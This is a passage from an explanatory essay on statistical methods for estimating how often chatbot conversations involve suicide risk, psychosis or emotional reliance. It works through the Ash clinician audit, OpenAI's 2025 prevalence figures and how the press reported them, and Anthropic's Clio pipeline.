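| Precision and recall | Precision and recall |
| PPI++ | The whole mix of conversations, including the prevalence |

Lee and colleagues argue for Rogan–Gladen because sensitivity and specificity describe how the judge treats cases and non-cases, so they can stay the same when the proportion of cases changes. Suppose half of a calibration set is cases and the judge has the error rates from the example. At a live flag rate of 0.20%, Rogan–Gladen still gives 0.11%. PPI++ would give about 9%, because it treats the set as a random sample of traffic. Using the precision measured on that set, 99.9%, would double the estimate to 0.22%.

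In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the true rate at 50% in the test data and varied it between 25% and 75% in the calibration data. Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased, while PPI and a method based on precision did not. However, the simulation held the judge's error rates constant, and they may change in live traffic. For example, if a popular television series about suicide led thousands of users to discuss its plot, the judge might wrongly flag many of those conversations, which would raise its false-positive rate even though the judge hadn't changed.

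The effect on each method depends on why the flag rate changed. Suppose it rises from 0.20% to 0.30% after estimators calibrated the judge, either because true cases doubled or because false flags did:

| | True cases doubled | False flags doubled |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 0.22% | 0.11% |
| Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Old precision and recall | 0.17% | 0.17% |
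| PPI++ with the old calibration set | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| New audit of flags, old recall | 0.22% | 0.11% |

The figures leave out sampling error. No method using only the old labels can distinguish the two situations, because the flag rate is 0.30% in both. Rogan–Gladen counts the whole rise as new cases, while old precision and PPI++ count only about half of it. Reading some of the new flags shows which explanation is right, if recall hasn't changed.

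Wu and Resnick describe the same pattern for classifiers that give scores. Some methods assume, as Rogan–Gladen effectively does, that the scores of cases and non-cases keep the same distributions. This assumption amplifies changes and can push estimates to 0% or 100%. Other methods assume that a given score always corresponds to the same chance of being a case, which dampens changes. In one simulation with a weak classifier, the true rate rose from 20% to 60%, but a method based on the second assumption estimated only 24%. In another, the second assumption was correct and the true rate was 33%, but a method based on the first assumption estimated 98%. With a strong classifier, even the wrong assumption gave estimates within eight percentage points of the true rate.

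They suggest choosing between the assumptions by asking whether the thing being counted shapes the text or results from it. The opinion of a person writing a product review shapes the words, so the first assumption is natural. Whether a review is helpful depends on how readers respond to the words, so the second fits better. By the same reasoning, counting users in crisis is closer to the first case, and counting replies that reviewers consider unsafe is closer to the second. But either assumption may fail when users start writing about new subjects.

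The safest calibration set is a recent one from the same traffic. Dobi and colleagues draw theirs with the same sampling probabilities as the sample for the estimate. If the judge makes more mistakes on popular or risky content, an error rate averaged over a convenient set of examples would be wrong for the views they want to measure.

### Bounds when error rates are unknown

Sometimes nobody has suitable labels from live traffic. Estimators can then use *partial identification*, which means reporting every prevalence that is compatible with the data and a few stated assumptions. Votes among models can't narrow the range on their own, but Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show how limits on the error rates can. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity is at least b, then:

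(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a

With a flag rate of 0.20%, a sensitivity of at least 50% and a specificity of at least 99.85%, prevalence lies between 0.05% and 0.40%. It is lowest if the judge catches every harmful interaction and makes as many false flags as the specificity bound allows. It is highest if every flag is correct and the judge misses half of the harmful interactions. If specificity could be as low as 99.8%, the lower end of the range would fall to zero.

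An audit of flags gives a better lower bound because prevalence can't be less than the flag rate times precision. In the example, auditing 400 flags shows that precision is at least 45%, so prevalence is at least 0.09%, whatever the recall. If we assume that recall is at least 50%, prevalence is at most 0.22%.

This works because the precision was measured. Assuming a value would be circular, as *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) points out in its analysis of COVID-19 tests. If the flag rate is 0.20%, assuming that at least 40% of flags are correct means assuming a prevalence of at least 0.08%. Limits on sensitivity and specificity constrain prevalence only when combined with the flag rate.

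If several models label each conversation, estimators should keep each model's answers, not just the vote count. In a test on toxic text with three models, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer found that using each model's accuracy limits roughly halved the width of the bounds. Stronger assumptions would narrow them further, but *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020), which calculated bounds on infections early in the pandemic, recommends collecting better data instead. For chatbot traffic, that mostly means reading more conversations that the judge did not flag.

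### Choosing a method

A correction isn't always necessary. Dobi and colleagues report the uncorrected rate until the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of it, or until the difference between the judge and human labels is large enough to look like a real trend. At a flag rate of 0.20%, the false-positive threshold is 0.02%. Confirming that a judge's false-positive rate is below that takes about 15,000 random non-cases with no false flags. Recall needs a separate check, because a judge that makes no false flags but misses half of the cases would produce an estimate of half the true prevalence.

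If the event is rare and people can read conversations from the period being measured, they should audit random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. The flagged sample provides an estimate of the judge's precision, and the unflagged sample puts an upper bound on how many cases the judge missed.

PPI++ is the better choice when people can label a random sample large enough to contain about 100 cases or more. That requires 5,000 conversations at a prevalence of 2% and 100,000 at 0.1%.

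The Rogan–Gladen correction suits calibration sets that are older than the live data or contain extra cases. Analysts should use it only if the non-cases came from ordinary traffic and the false-positive rate is well below the likely prevalence, and they should pair it with the Lang–Reiczigel interval. If no labels meet these conditions, they should publish bounds on the prevalence and state the assumptions behind them.

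In the running example, the event is rare and people can read live conversations, so analysts should use the audits of both flagged and unflagged conversations. If people confirm 200 of 400 flags and find no cases among 5,000 unflagged conversations, the judge correctly flagged between 0.09% and 0.11% of all traffic and missed cases amounting to at most about 0.06% of it. The analysts could then report a prevalence between 0.09% and 0.17% without assuming a recall figure.

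## A clinician-checked audit of 20,000 conversations

Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support. They published the count at almost every step, so readers can recalculate the results. They mainly aimed to find failures, meaning conversations in which a user was at risk but received no crisis resources. They counted both suicidal thoughts and self-harm without an intent to die as risks.

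Ash has two layers of protection. The conversational model can offer crisis resources itself, usually the American crisis line, 988. A separate safety classifier looks for signs of risk and triggers standard measures such as a banner with crisis resources.

### From 20,000 sessions to three failures

Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 random sessions from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. An LLM judge assessed each session four times. A single yes was enough to flag a session in the September sample, but the December sample required three. The researchers set aside the flagged sessions that Ash's safety classifier had also caught, and two clinical psychologists read the other flagged sessions.

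| Step | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Yes verdicts needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | – |
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Flagged sessions the safety classifier also caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Flagged sessions left for the psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed cases | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed cases in which Ash gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
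| Failures | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved self-harm, not suicidal thoughts. In one, the user wrote "SH" at the end of the session, and the psychologists thought it could mean self-harm. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but didn't give a hotline number until two sessions later. In the third, Ash helped calm an urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources. The user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later. Because two of the three users got the resources in another session, a count of users over a longer period might include only one failure.

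This design finds failures efficiently, since the psychologists had to read only 344 of the 20,000 sessions. It is much less useful for estimating prevalence, because nobody checked whether the users in the 456 sessions that the classifier caught were really at risk, and nobody at this stage read any of the 19,200 sessions that the judge didn't flag. The 80 confirmed cases make up 0.4% of all sessions. If all 456 unchecked cases were real too, the total would be 2.7%, plus any cases that the judge missed.

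### The blinded sample

The first version of the paper stopped at this point and described its failure rate as a lower bound. For the revised version, Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 random sessions from the 20,000 and had blinded clinicians label them. With the judge's threshold at three of four runs, the results were:

| | Clinicians: case | Clinicians: not a case |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: flagged | 6 | 5 |
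| Judge: not flagged | 0 | 589 |

The judge's sensitivity was 6/6 (95% interval 54% to 100%), and its specificity was 589/594, or 99.2% (98.1% to 99.7%). Its precision was 6/11, or 55% (Clopper–Pearson interval 23% to 83%). Ash gave crisis resources in all six cases.

The judge used a fairly narrow definition of risk. Its instructions generally exclude urges to self-harm that the user is resisting with coping strategies. They also exclude most passive thoughts of death if the user explicitly denies intent and is seeking help. A study that counted every mention of wanting to die would probably find a higher rate.

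### Three estimates of prevalence

The direct estimate, from the clinicians' labels alone, is 1.0%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 2.2%.

The Rogan–Gladen formula also uses the judge's flags on all 20,000 sessions. The flags have to come from the threshold at which the researchers measured the judge's error rates, three of four runs, so the total of 800 is the wrong number to use. In September, 231 sessions received one yes and 87 received two, which leaves 258 with three or four. Adding December's 224 gives 482 flags, a flag rate of 2.41%. The estimate is then:

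(0.0241 + 0.9916 − 1) / (1 + 0.9916 − 1) ≈ 1.6%

Using all 800 flags by mistake would have doubled it to 3.2%.

This estimate depends heavily on specificity, which is based on just five false flags. Prevalence would be about 0.5% if specificity were 98.1%, the bottom of its reported interval, and about 2.1% if it were 99.7%, the top. Sensitivity could be as low as 54%, which would raise the estimate to 2.9%. The Lang–Reiczigel interval, which allows for uncertainty in both error rates, runs from about 0.8% to 2.8%.

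A third estimate multiplies the flag rate by precision and divides by recall:

| Method | Figures used | Prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct count | 6 cases in 600 | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.2% |
| Precision and recall | Flag rate 2.41%, precision 6/11, recall 6/6 | 1.3% | 0.6% to 2.0%, if recall is 100% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Flag rate 2.41%, specificity 589/594, sensitivity 6/6 | 1.6% | 0.8% to 2.8% |

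The estimates differ because the judge flagged 1.8% of the blinded sample but 2.4% of all sessions. The direct count leaves out the extra flags, the precision method counts 55% of them as real cases, and Rogan–Gladen counts nearly all of them. The gap between the two flag rates is probably due to chance. At the overall rate, a random sample of 600 would contain about 14 flags on average, and 11 or fewer about 22% of the time.

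The middle figure is the most reasonable single estimate. PPI++, which is designed for cases like this one where the 600 sessions are a random sample of the 20,000, also gives 1.3%. But all three methods depend on the same six cases, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm the estimate. A larger blinded sample would improve it far more than another formula would.

The estimate also implies a rough miss rate for the safety classifier. If 1.3% of sessions were cases, the 20,000 sessions contained about 263 cases, and the classifier missed at least 80 of them, or about 30%. Ash's safety therefore depends heavily on the conversational model, which gave crisis resources in 77 of those 80 sessions.

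### What no failures in 600 sessions can show

None of the 600 sessions was a failure, so Stamatis and colleagues use the rule of three to put an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate across all sessions. The arithmetic is right, but the bound is less reassuring than it sounds, because Ash could fail only if a user was at risk, and only six of the 600 sessions involved such a user. If 1% of sessions involve someone at risk, a chatbot that never gave anyone crisis resources would still fail in only 1% of sessions.

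The failure rate among at-risk sessions is far less certain, because the blinded sample contains only six of them. Ash handled all six successfully, so the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval comes from:

(1 − failure rate)^6 = 0.025

failure rate = 1 − 0.025^(1/6) ≈ 46%

The one-sided bound is 39%. With either bound, six cases are too few to rule out frequent failures. A chatbot that failed one at-risk user in three would still have a 9% chance of handling all six correctly.

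To show that the failure rate among at-risk sessions is below 5%, clinicians would need to review about 60 at-risk sessions and find no failures. If 1% of sessions are at-risk, they would have to read about 6,000 random sessions to find 60. If they read only sessions that the judge had flagged, they would need about 110, but they would learn nothing about the at-risk sessions the judge missed.

Stamatis and colleagues try to allow for those missed cases by adjusting the three known failures for the judge's sensitivity. At 100% sensitivity, the estimate stays at three. At 54%, the lower end of the interval, it rises to about 5.5, or 0.028% of the 20,000 sessions. The blinded sample alone is compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.5%, or 100 sessions.

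The adjustment assumes that the judge recognises failures as easily as it recognises other cases, which may not be true. The judge reads the whole session, including Ash's replies, so a message about a crisis line could be a clue that the user is at risk, and failures lack that clue. Ash may also fail because the user's language is vague, which would make the session harder for the judge too. All six cases that tested the judge's sensitivity in the blinded sample contained crisis resources, so they don't measure how well it finds sessions without them.

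The audit also counts a response as a success if Ash provided the resources, whether or not the user used them. In *Chatbot Safety*, a commentary on the audit, Insel (2026) notes that there is little evidence that showing a crisis line is effective. He cites a single study in which about a third of users said they would follow through, but the researchers didn't verify how many called.

### Five failure rates from three failures

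The paper's headline failure rate is 3/800, or 0.38%. Dividing the same three failures by other totals gives very different rates:

| Three failures as a share of | Number of sessions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Sessions flagged at either month's threshold | 800 | 0.38% |
| Sessions flagged in at least three of four runs | 482 | 0.62% |
| Estimated at-risk sessions, at a prevalence of 1.3% | about 263 | about 1.1% |
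| Confirmed cases that the safety classifier missed | 80 | 3.8% |

The total of 800 sessions is hard to interpret because it combines two flagging thresholds. Stamatis and colleagues describe the 0.38% rate as covering only sessions flagged at the December threshold, but 318 of the 800 were September sessions that fell below it. If they had used the September threshold in both months, the total would have been larger and the rate might have been lower, even if Ash had behaved the same way.

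They respond to concerns about the threshold by saying it hid no failures in September. All three failures received a yes in at least three runs, and none of the 318 sessions with one or two yes verdicts was a failure. Using the rule of three, they put the failure rate in that group below 0.94%. This is useful evidence that the higher threshold loses few failures. But the 318 are flagged sessions, not confirmed cases, so the bound has the same weakness as the one from the 600 random sessions, and it doesn't cover sessions the judge never flagged.

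Mixing thresholds would also distort a comparison between the two months. The number of flagged sessions fell by 61%, from 576 to 224, but with the stricter threshold applied to both months, it fell by only 13%, from 258 to 224. Chance could easily explain the smaller drop.

Even at a single threshold, flagged sessions are a poor denominator, because about half of them may be false flags. A less precise judge would flag more harmless sessions and make Ash's failure rate look lower. The number of people at risk doesn't depend on the judge, so the fourth row comes closest to the chance that Ash fails someone at risk. Its 1.1% is still rough, because it assumes that the judge flagged every failure and that users received crisis resources whenever the safety classifier caught their session.

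Stamatis and colleagues point out that the 0.5% bound and the 0.38% failure rate are of the same order of magnitude. This comparison isn't informative, because the bound is a share of all sessions and the failure rate is a share of flagged ones. The three failures are 0.015% of all sessions, and the bound is about 33 times that.

Reading the 456 sessions that the classifier flagged would have improved the estimate considerably. At five minutes each, that would have taken one clinician about 38 hours. It would have replaced much of the guesswork about the number of at-risk sessions with a count, and shown whether users in those sessions actually received crisis resources.

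### Whose sessions, and who checked them

The sessions came from users who had opted in to the use of their data. People who are secretive about self-harm may be less likely to opt in, in which case the estimated prevalence would be too low for Ash as a whole.

Ash is also a specialised product. Slingshot AI's *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025) describes a model that the company pre-trained on behavioural-health data and its clinical team then fine-tuned, including on how to handle critical moments. People come to Ash for emotional support, so they probably disclose suicidal thoughts more often than users of a general chatbot. The prevalence of about 1%, the failure rate and the judge's precision are therefore not reliable estimates for a general chatbot. If the judge had the same error rates but only one session in 10,000 contained a case, only about 1% of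 its flags would be correct.

Stamatis and colleagues accept some of these limits. They present the audit as a demonstration of the method for suicide and self-harm, and say that broader claims about the method would require tests on other kinds of risk. In the first version, they also caution that results could differ for some groups, such as people recently discharged from psychiatric care or those with acute psychosis or mania.

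Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which has an interest in a low failure rate. Blinding the clinicians doesn't affect what the authors count as a failure or which rate they emphasise. The first version reported a failure rate of 0% for suicide risk and 0.015% for self-harm, and it argued that the three failures were edge cases. The revised version still describes their unusual features but counts all three as failures in every reported figure. It also adds the blinded sample, which makes it possible to check the judge's false flags, a check the first version had left to future studies.

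Some of the outside commentary was not independent. Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, repeated the figure of 3 in 800 and called the data "reassuring", while noting that they were a lower bound. Slingshot AI had named him to its advisory board when it launched Ash.

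## Reading OpenAI's 2025 figures on mental-health crises

Readers can recalculate the results of the Ash audit, but not OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT, because OpenAI gave only the final percentages when it published them on October 27, 2025. Readers can still use the exact wording of the estimates and some arithmetic to work out which interpretations are justified.

### What the six percentages count

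For each of three conditions, OpenAI estimated a share of the users active in a given week and a share of messages:

| Condition | Weekly users | Messages | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania" |
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% | Users: conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Messages: "explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent" |
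| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT" |

These figures count signs in text, not diagnoses. The definitions come from OpenAI's internal guides, called taxonomies, which describe sensitive conversations and good and bad responses to them. The mental-health taxonomy also covers milder signs, such as isolated delusions, but OpenAI describes the 0.07% figure as covering only emergencies. OpenAI gives no separate figure for depression because it considered that its work on suicide and self-harm already addressed the most acute form. It also gives no figure for self-harm without suicidal intent. The post puts self-harm and suicide under one heading, but both percentages there refer only to suicide.

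Adding the three user shares would overstate the total, because some users show signs of more than one condition. The share of weekly users showing at least one of the signs could range from 0.15%, if the groups overlapped as much as possible, to 0.37%, if they didn't overlap at all.

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The 0.15% of users includes only people who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages also includes those that only hint at suicidal thoughts. A message such as "everyone would be better off without me" could therefore be counted in the second figure without its sender being counted in the first.

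Dividing one suicide figure by the other is therefore meaningless. The user share is three times the message share for suicide, seven times for psychosis or mania, and five times for emotional reliance. The lower ratio for suicide could mean that each suicidal user sends more of the relevant messages than users in the other groups, or it could result from the broader definition used for messages. If only 0.02% of messages met the stricter definition used for users, the ratio for suicide would be 7.5. The figures also don't include the share of users who express any suicidal thoughts, including implicit ones. That share is probably well above 0.15%, since milder signs are usually more common than severe ones.

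Rounding makes even the consistent pairs hard to compare. A published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so for psychosis or mania the ratio of the user share to the message share could be between about 4 and 15.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it left out

OpenAI said its estimates "may change materially" as it refines its taxonomies and methods and as its users' behaviour changes. It described detecting suicide-related conversations as an ongoing area of research, and warned that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. In a footnote, it explained the trade-off between precision and recall.

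However, OpenAI did not publish the precision or the recall. It also left out:

- how many users and messages it sampled, from which dates, and which users it excluded
- any confidence intervals
- the rule for deciding when a user counts as affected
- whether it corrected the percentages for the classifier's errors.

The missing sample size may be the least important omission. If OpenAI sampled 100,000 users at random, 0.07% would be 70 people, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.055% to 0.088%. With a million users, the interval would be only slightly wider than the range of values that round to 0.07%.

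Whether OpenAI corrected the figures matters far more, because uncorrected ones could be too high or too low.

It is also unclear what OpenAI checked its classifier against. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses, analysed and rated the model's responses, and gave general guidance. Outside experts reviewed the company's definitions. OpenAI's description of the clinicians' tasks doesn't include labelling real users' messages for signs of a crisis, and a prevalence estimate needs such labels as a reference.

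### How accurate the classifier would have to be

Suppose that 0.07% is an uncorrected flag rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.07% of unaffected users would produce this figure even if no user showed signs of psychosis or mania. That is a specificity of 99.93%, which would be excellent for most purposes. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the true prevalence at this and higher levels of specificity:

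| Specificity, per user-week | Flagged users who are true cases | True prevalence if sensitivity is 90% | True prevalence if sensitivity is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.93% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 99.95% | 29% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 99.965% | 50% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| 99.98% | 71% | 0.06% | 0.10% |
| 99.99% | 86% | 0.07% | 0.12% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 0.08% | 0.14% |

For most of the flagged users to be true cases, specificity has to be above 99.965%, which means fewer than one false flag for about every 2,900 unaffected users. For the 0.15% figures, it has to be above 99.925%. For the 0.01% of messages, it has to be above 99.995%, or fewer than one false flag in 20,000 messages.

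A figure can also be right by accident, as in the third row. If half of the flags are false and the classifier misses half of the cases, the errors cancel and the flag rate equals the true prevalence.

If the published 0.07% is a raw flag rate, the classifier's specificity can't be much below 99.93%, because false flags alone would then exceed 0.07% of users. This rules out the judge in the million-conversation example, which had a specificity of 99.9%.

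It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's classifier reached a specificity of 99.965%. The judge in the Ash audit had a specificity of 99.2%, which would be far too low here, but Ash's users discuss their mental health much more than ChatGPT's users do. The judge that Williams and colleagues used on ChatGPT traffic had a specificity of at least 99.996%, but it was labelling the model's unsafe replies, not users' symptoms. That figure is also per reply, and a week of messages gives more chances for a false flag.

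The flags seem to be concentrated among certain users. ChatGPT's users sent about 26 messages a week each in July 2025, so if flags fell at random on 0.01% of messages, they would affect about 0.26% of users, not 0.07%. If OpenAI counted every user with a flagged message, those users must have averaged several flagged messages each. They could be people in a real crisis, but they could also be novelists and role-players whose messages a classifier repeatedly mislabels.

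OpenAI could settle much of this with a modest audit of 400 randomly chosen flagged users, which would measure precision to within about five percentage points. Showing that specificity is above 99.965% would take much more work, because reviewers would have to read about 8,600 unaffected user-weeks, or roughly 220,000 messages, without finding a false flag. OpenAI may have already done a similar audit. If so, publishing the result would make the 0.07% figure far more informative.

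### The 65–80% fall in bad responses

In the same post, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's responses had improved after it updated the default model on October 3. It estimated that, in production, the new model gave responses that "do not fully comply" with OpenAI's taxonomies 65% less often in challenging mental-health conversations and about 80% less often where emotional reliance was the concern. For self-harm and suicide, it reported a 65% fall in such responses, but it rolled out additional safeguards along with the new model, so that figure doesn't isolate the model's effect. All three reductions are relative to the version of GPT-5 released on August 15.

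These are relative changes, and OpenAI published neither the starting rate nor the final one, so we can't calculate how often the model still responds badly. At the July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, 0.05% is nine million messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If 10% of them received a non-compliant response in August, a 65% fall would reduce the weekly number from 900,000 to 315,000. If 1% did, it would fall from 90,000 to 31,500. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes a warning from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that companies tend to share information suggesting they have the problem under control.

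"Do not fully comply" can also cover failures of very different severity. Suppose 95 of 100 non-compliant responses are slightly clumsy and five are dangerous. If the update removed 65 of the clumsy responses and none of the dangerous ones, OpenAI could correctly report a 65% fall.

OpenAI used the same taxonomies to teach the model how to respond and to track its performance, so the measured improvement shows only that the model better meets OpenAI's own standard. If that standard is wrong about what helps a person in crisis, the model could meet it more often without helping anyone more.

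OpenAI also reported automated tests and comparisons by clinicians. The fourth column below is calculated from the third:

| Area | Fall in non-compliant responses in production | Compliance on the automated test, August to October | Fall in failures on that test | Fall in undesired responses according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% |
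| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% |

The jump from 27% to 92% comes from more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, so it does not mean that ChatGPT used to mishandle 73% of conversations with people in crisis. The new tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) target existing models' weaknesses, which favours a new model. A new model with just as many weaknesses in different places would score better than its predecessor on tests aimed mainly at the predecessor's weaknesses.

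The addendum came out on the same day as the post, and its scores match the post's for mental health and emotional reliance but not for self-harm. In the post, the share of acceptable self-harm responses rose from 77% to 91%. In the addendum, it rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on a test for users' intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% on a test for requests for instructions. The two documents probably use different conversations or a different pass mark, since the addendum checks only for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. Failures fell by 61% on the post's test and by 44% to 47% on the addendum's, so the size of the improvement depends partly on the test. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that OpenAI gives "vanishingly little detail" about what these tests contain beyond the names of the categories.

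Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. These smaller percentages neither contradict nor confirm the 65–80%, because the two comparisons used different older models, conversations and graders.

OpenAI's reported reductions in undesirable responses are also less precise than they look. Its mental-health comparison found a 39% fall from GPT-4o to the newer model in a sample of 677 responses. If half of those responses came from each model and clinicians disliked half of GPT-4o's, the 95% interval around that fall would run from about 26% to 50%. If they disliked only a fifth of GPT-4o's, it would run from about 13% to 57%.

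### What the clinicians agreed about

OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a response from the model was desirable. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported the same result as disagreement on up to 29% of responses. These figures don't measure how often clinicians would agree that a user was manic, delusional or suicidal, so they can't serve as a margin of error for the 0.07% or the 0.15%.

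Agreement about users could be higher or lower. If it follows the pattern Moore and colleagues found, it is lower for the psychosis figure than for the suicide figure.

The clinicians' agreement on responses is modest after correcting for chance. If each clinician called half of the responses undesirable, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance, and agreement of 71–77% would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each called a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI did not publish the share of responses the clinicians called undesirable, so readers can't tell which range applies. Either way, the judgments behind the 39–52% improvement depended considerably on which clinician made them.

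### From percentages to headlines

OpenAI's post gives percentages rather than numbers of people. Journalists calculated the numbers by multiplying those percentages by 800 million, the weekly user count that OpenAI's chief executive had recently announced. Platformer's estimates were 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy bond to the chatbot, and 1.2 million whose conversations indicated plans to harm themselves.

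The multiplication is correct, but the resulting user counts look more certain than the percentages do. For example, 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000, but rounding alone means the count could be anywhere from 520,000 to 600,000. If specificity were 99.965%, about 280,000 of the 560,000 would be false flags. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI's sample represented all 800 million users. If the sample excluded logged-out users or people who had opted out of data use, the rate among them is unknown.

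The descriptions of the figures also changed as news outlets repeated them. According to The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week*, about 1.2 million users talk to the chatbot about suicidal ideation each week. This applies OpenAI's broad definition for messages to its count of users, which covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. The body of the article quotes the narrower wording correctly. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%. That can't be right, because the 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning would then be part of a group half their size.

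Journalists were still using the figures in 2026. In April, Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026) carried an extract from an article in the health-news outlet STAT. The extract repeated the percentages and the count of 800 million users, with the argument that even if imprecise, the figures imply that hundreds of thousands of people in serious distress use a chatbot.

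This argument holds even if the errors are fairly large. Depending on the overlap, the flags for suicide and for psychosis or mania would together cover between 1.2 million and 1.76 million people. If only a sixth of them were true cases, that would still be at least 200,000. Surveys of the general population also make a number of that size plausible. According to a figure cited by Platformer, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. This makes it very unlikely that almost none of ChatGPT's users are suicidal, but a yearly rate for one age group can't confirm a weekly rate of 0.15% among those users. It is also unclear how many suicidal users tell the chatbot so in words that a classifier can recognise.

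Some reports combined the old percentage with a newer number of users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week but gave no new estimate of how many were in crisis. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* then multiplied 900 million by the old 0.15% to get "over 1.35 million people" expressing suicidal plans or intent every week.

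NPR's estimate of 1.35 million is 150,000 higher than the October 2025 figure of 1.2 million. The whole increase comes from growth in the number of users, because the calculation assumes that the share stayed at 0.15%. Newer users may confide in the chatbot more or less often than earlier ones, and OpenAI had warned that changes in its users' behaviour could alter the estimates. NPR cautioned that its result depends on whether the figure of 900 million users is accurate, but the 0.15% is more doubtful, since counting active accounts is much easier than detecting suicidal intent.

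### Later figures from OpenAI

When the figures came out, Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release updated data within six months or a year. As of October 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate of the share of users or messages with signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal intent or emotional reliance. Its later publications are mostly about how the model responds.

The most relevant of them, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), came two weeks after the original post. It describes early measurements from A/B tests, in which different users receive different models, comparing how often the models gave undesired responses in sensitive situations. OpenAI cautioned that the results had "wide error bars" because such responses are extremely rare and the tests were relatively small. It published the direction of each change and how confident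 it was in that direction, but no rates.

Those measurements didn't always agree with the test suites. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the suite but better in live use, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant also did slightly worse on the suite and slightly better in live use, though with low confidence. OpenAI describes the suite as close to a worst case, mostly very long conversations that already contain bad responses from earlier models. A large gain on such a suite, like the one from 27% to 92%, is therefore weak evidence about the size of any gain in ordinary conversations.

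OpenAI published absolute rates in 2026, but they were for the model's behaviour. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the final response, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated, for example, that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would potentially violate its harassment policy before any other safeguards acted. OpenAI called the method experimental and said the estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

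Other releases contain even less to update the 2025 figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance during online experiments, but does not give the rates. For GPT-Live, a voice model released in July, OpenAI reported scores on synthetic spoken prompts and warned that they do not indicate performance across production traffic. In its September safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared the model's responses to challenging requests with those of its predecessor.

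In October, Digital Trends reported OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed the company's safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. The same month, The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* covered the company's first report on teenage users. The article's figures are about time spent on ChatGPT and responses to break reminders, not how many teenagers show signs of a crisis.

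## Anthropic's Clio and estimation without human readers

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published much more than OpenAI about how it produces its figures, including its prompts, sample sizes and error checks. In its method, language models do nearly all the reading, and most analysts see only descriptions of groups of conversations. This protects users' privacy but makes the results harder to check.

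### From a conversation to a cluster

Clio is Anthropic's tool for finding out what people use Claude for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns a random sample of conversations into a map of subjects:

1. *Facet extraction.* A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for or how concerning the conversation is on a scale of 1 to 5. Each answer is a *facet*. Answers to open questions are at most two sentences long, and the prompt tells the model to leave out names and other identifying details.
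2. *Embedding.* Another model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. *Clustering.* An algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into k groups. It assigns each summary to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. *Naming.* Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 random summaries from a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description.
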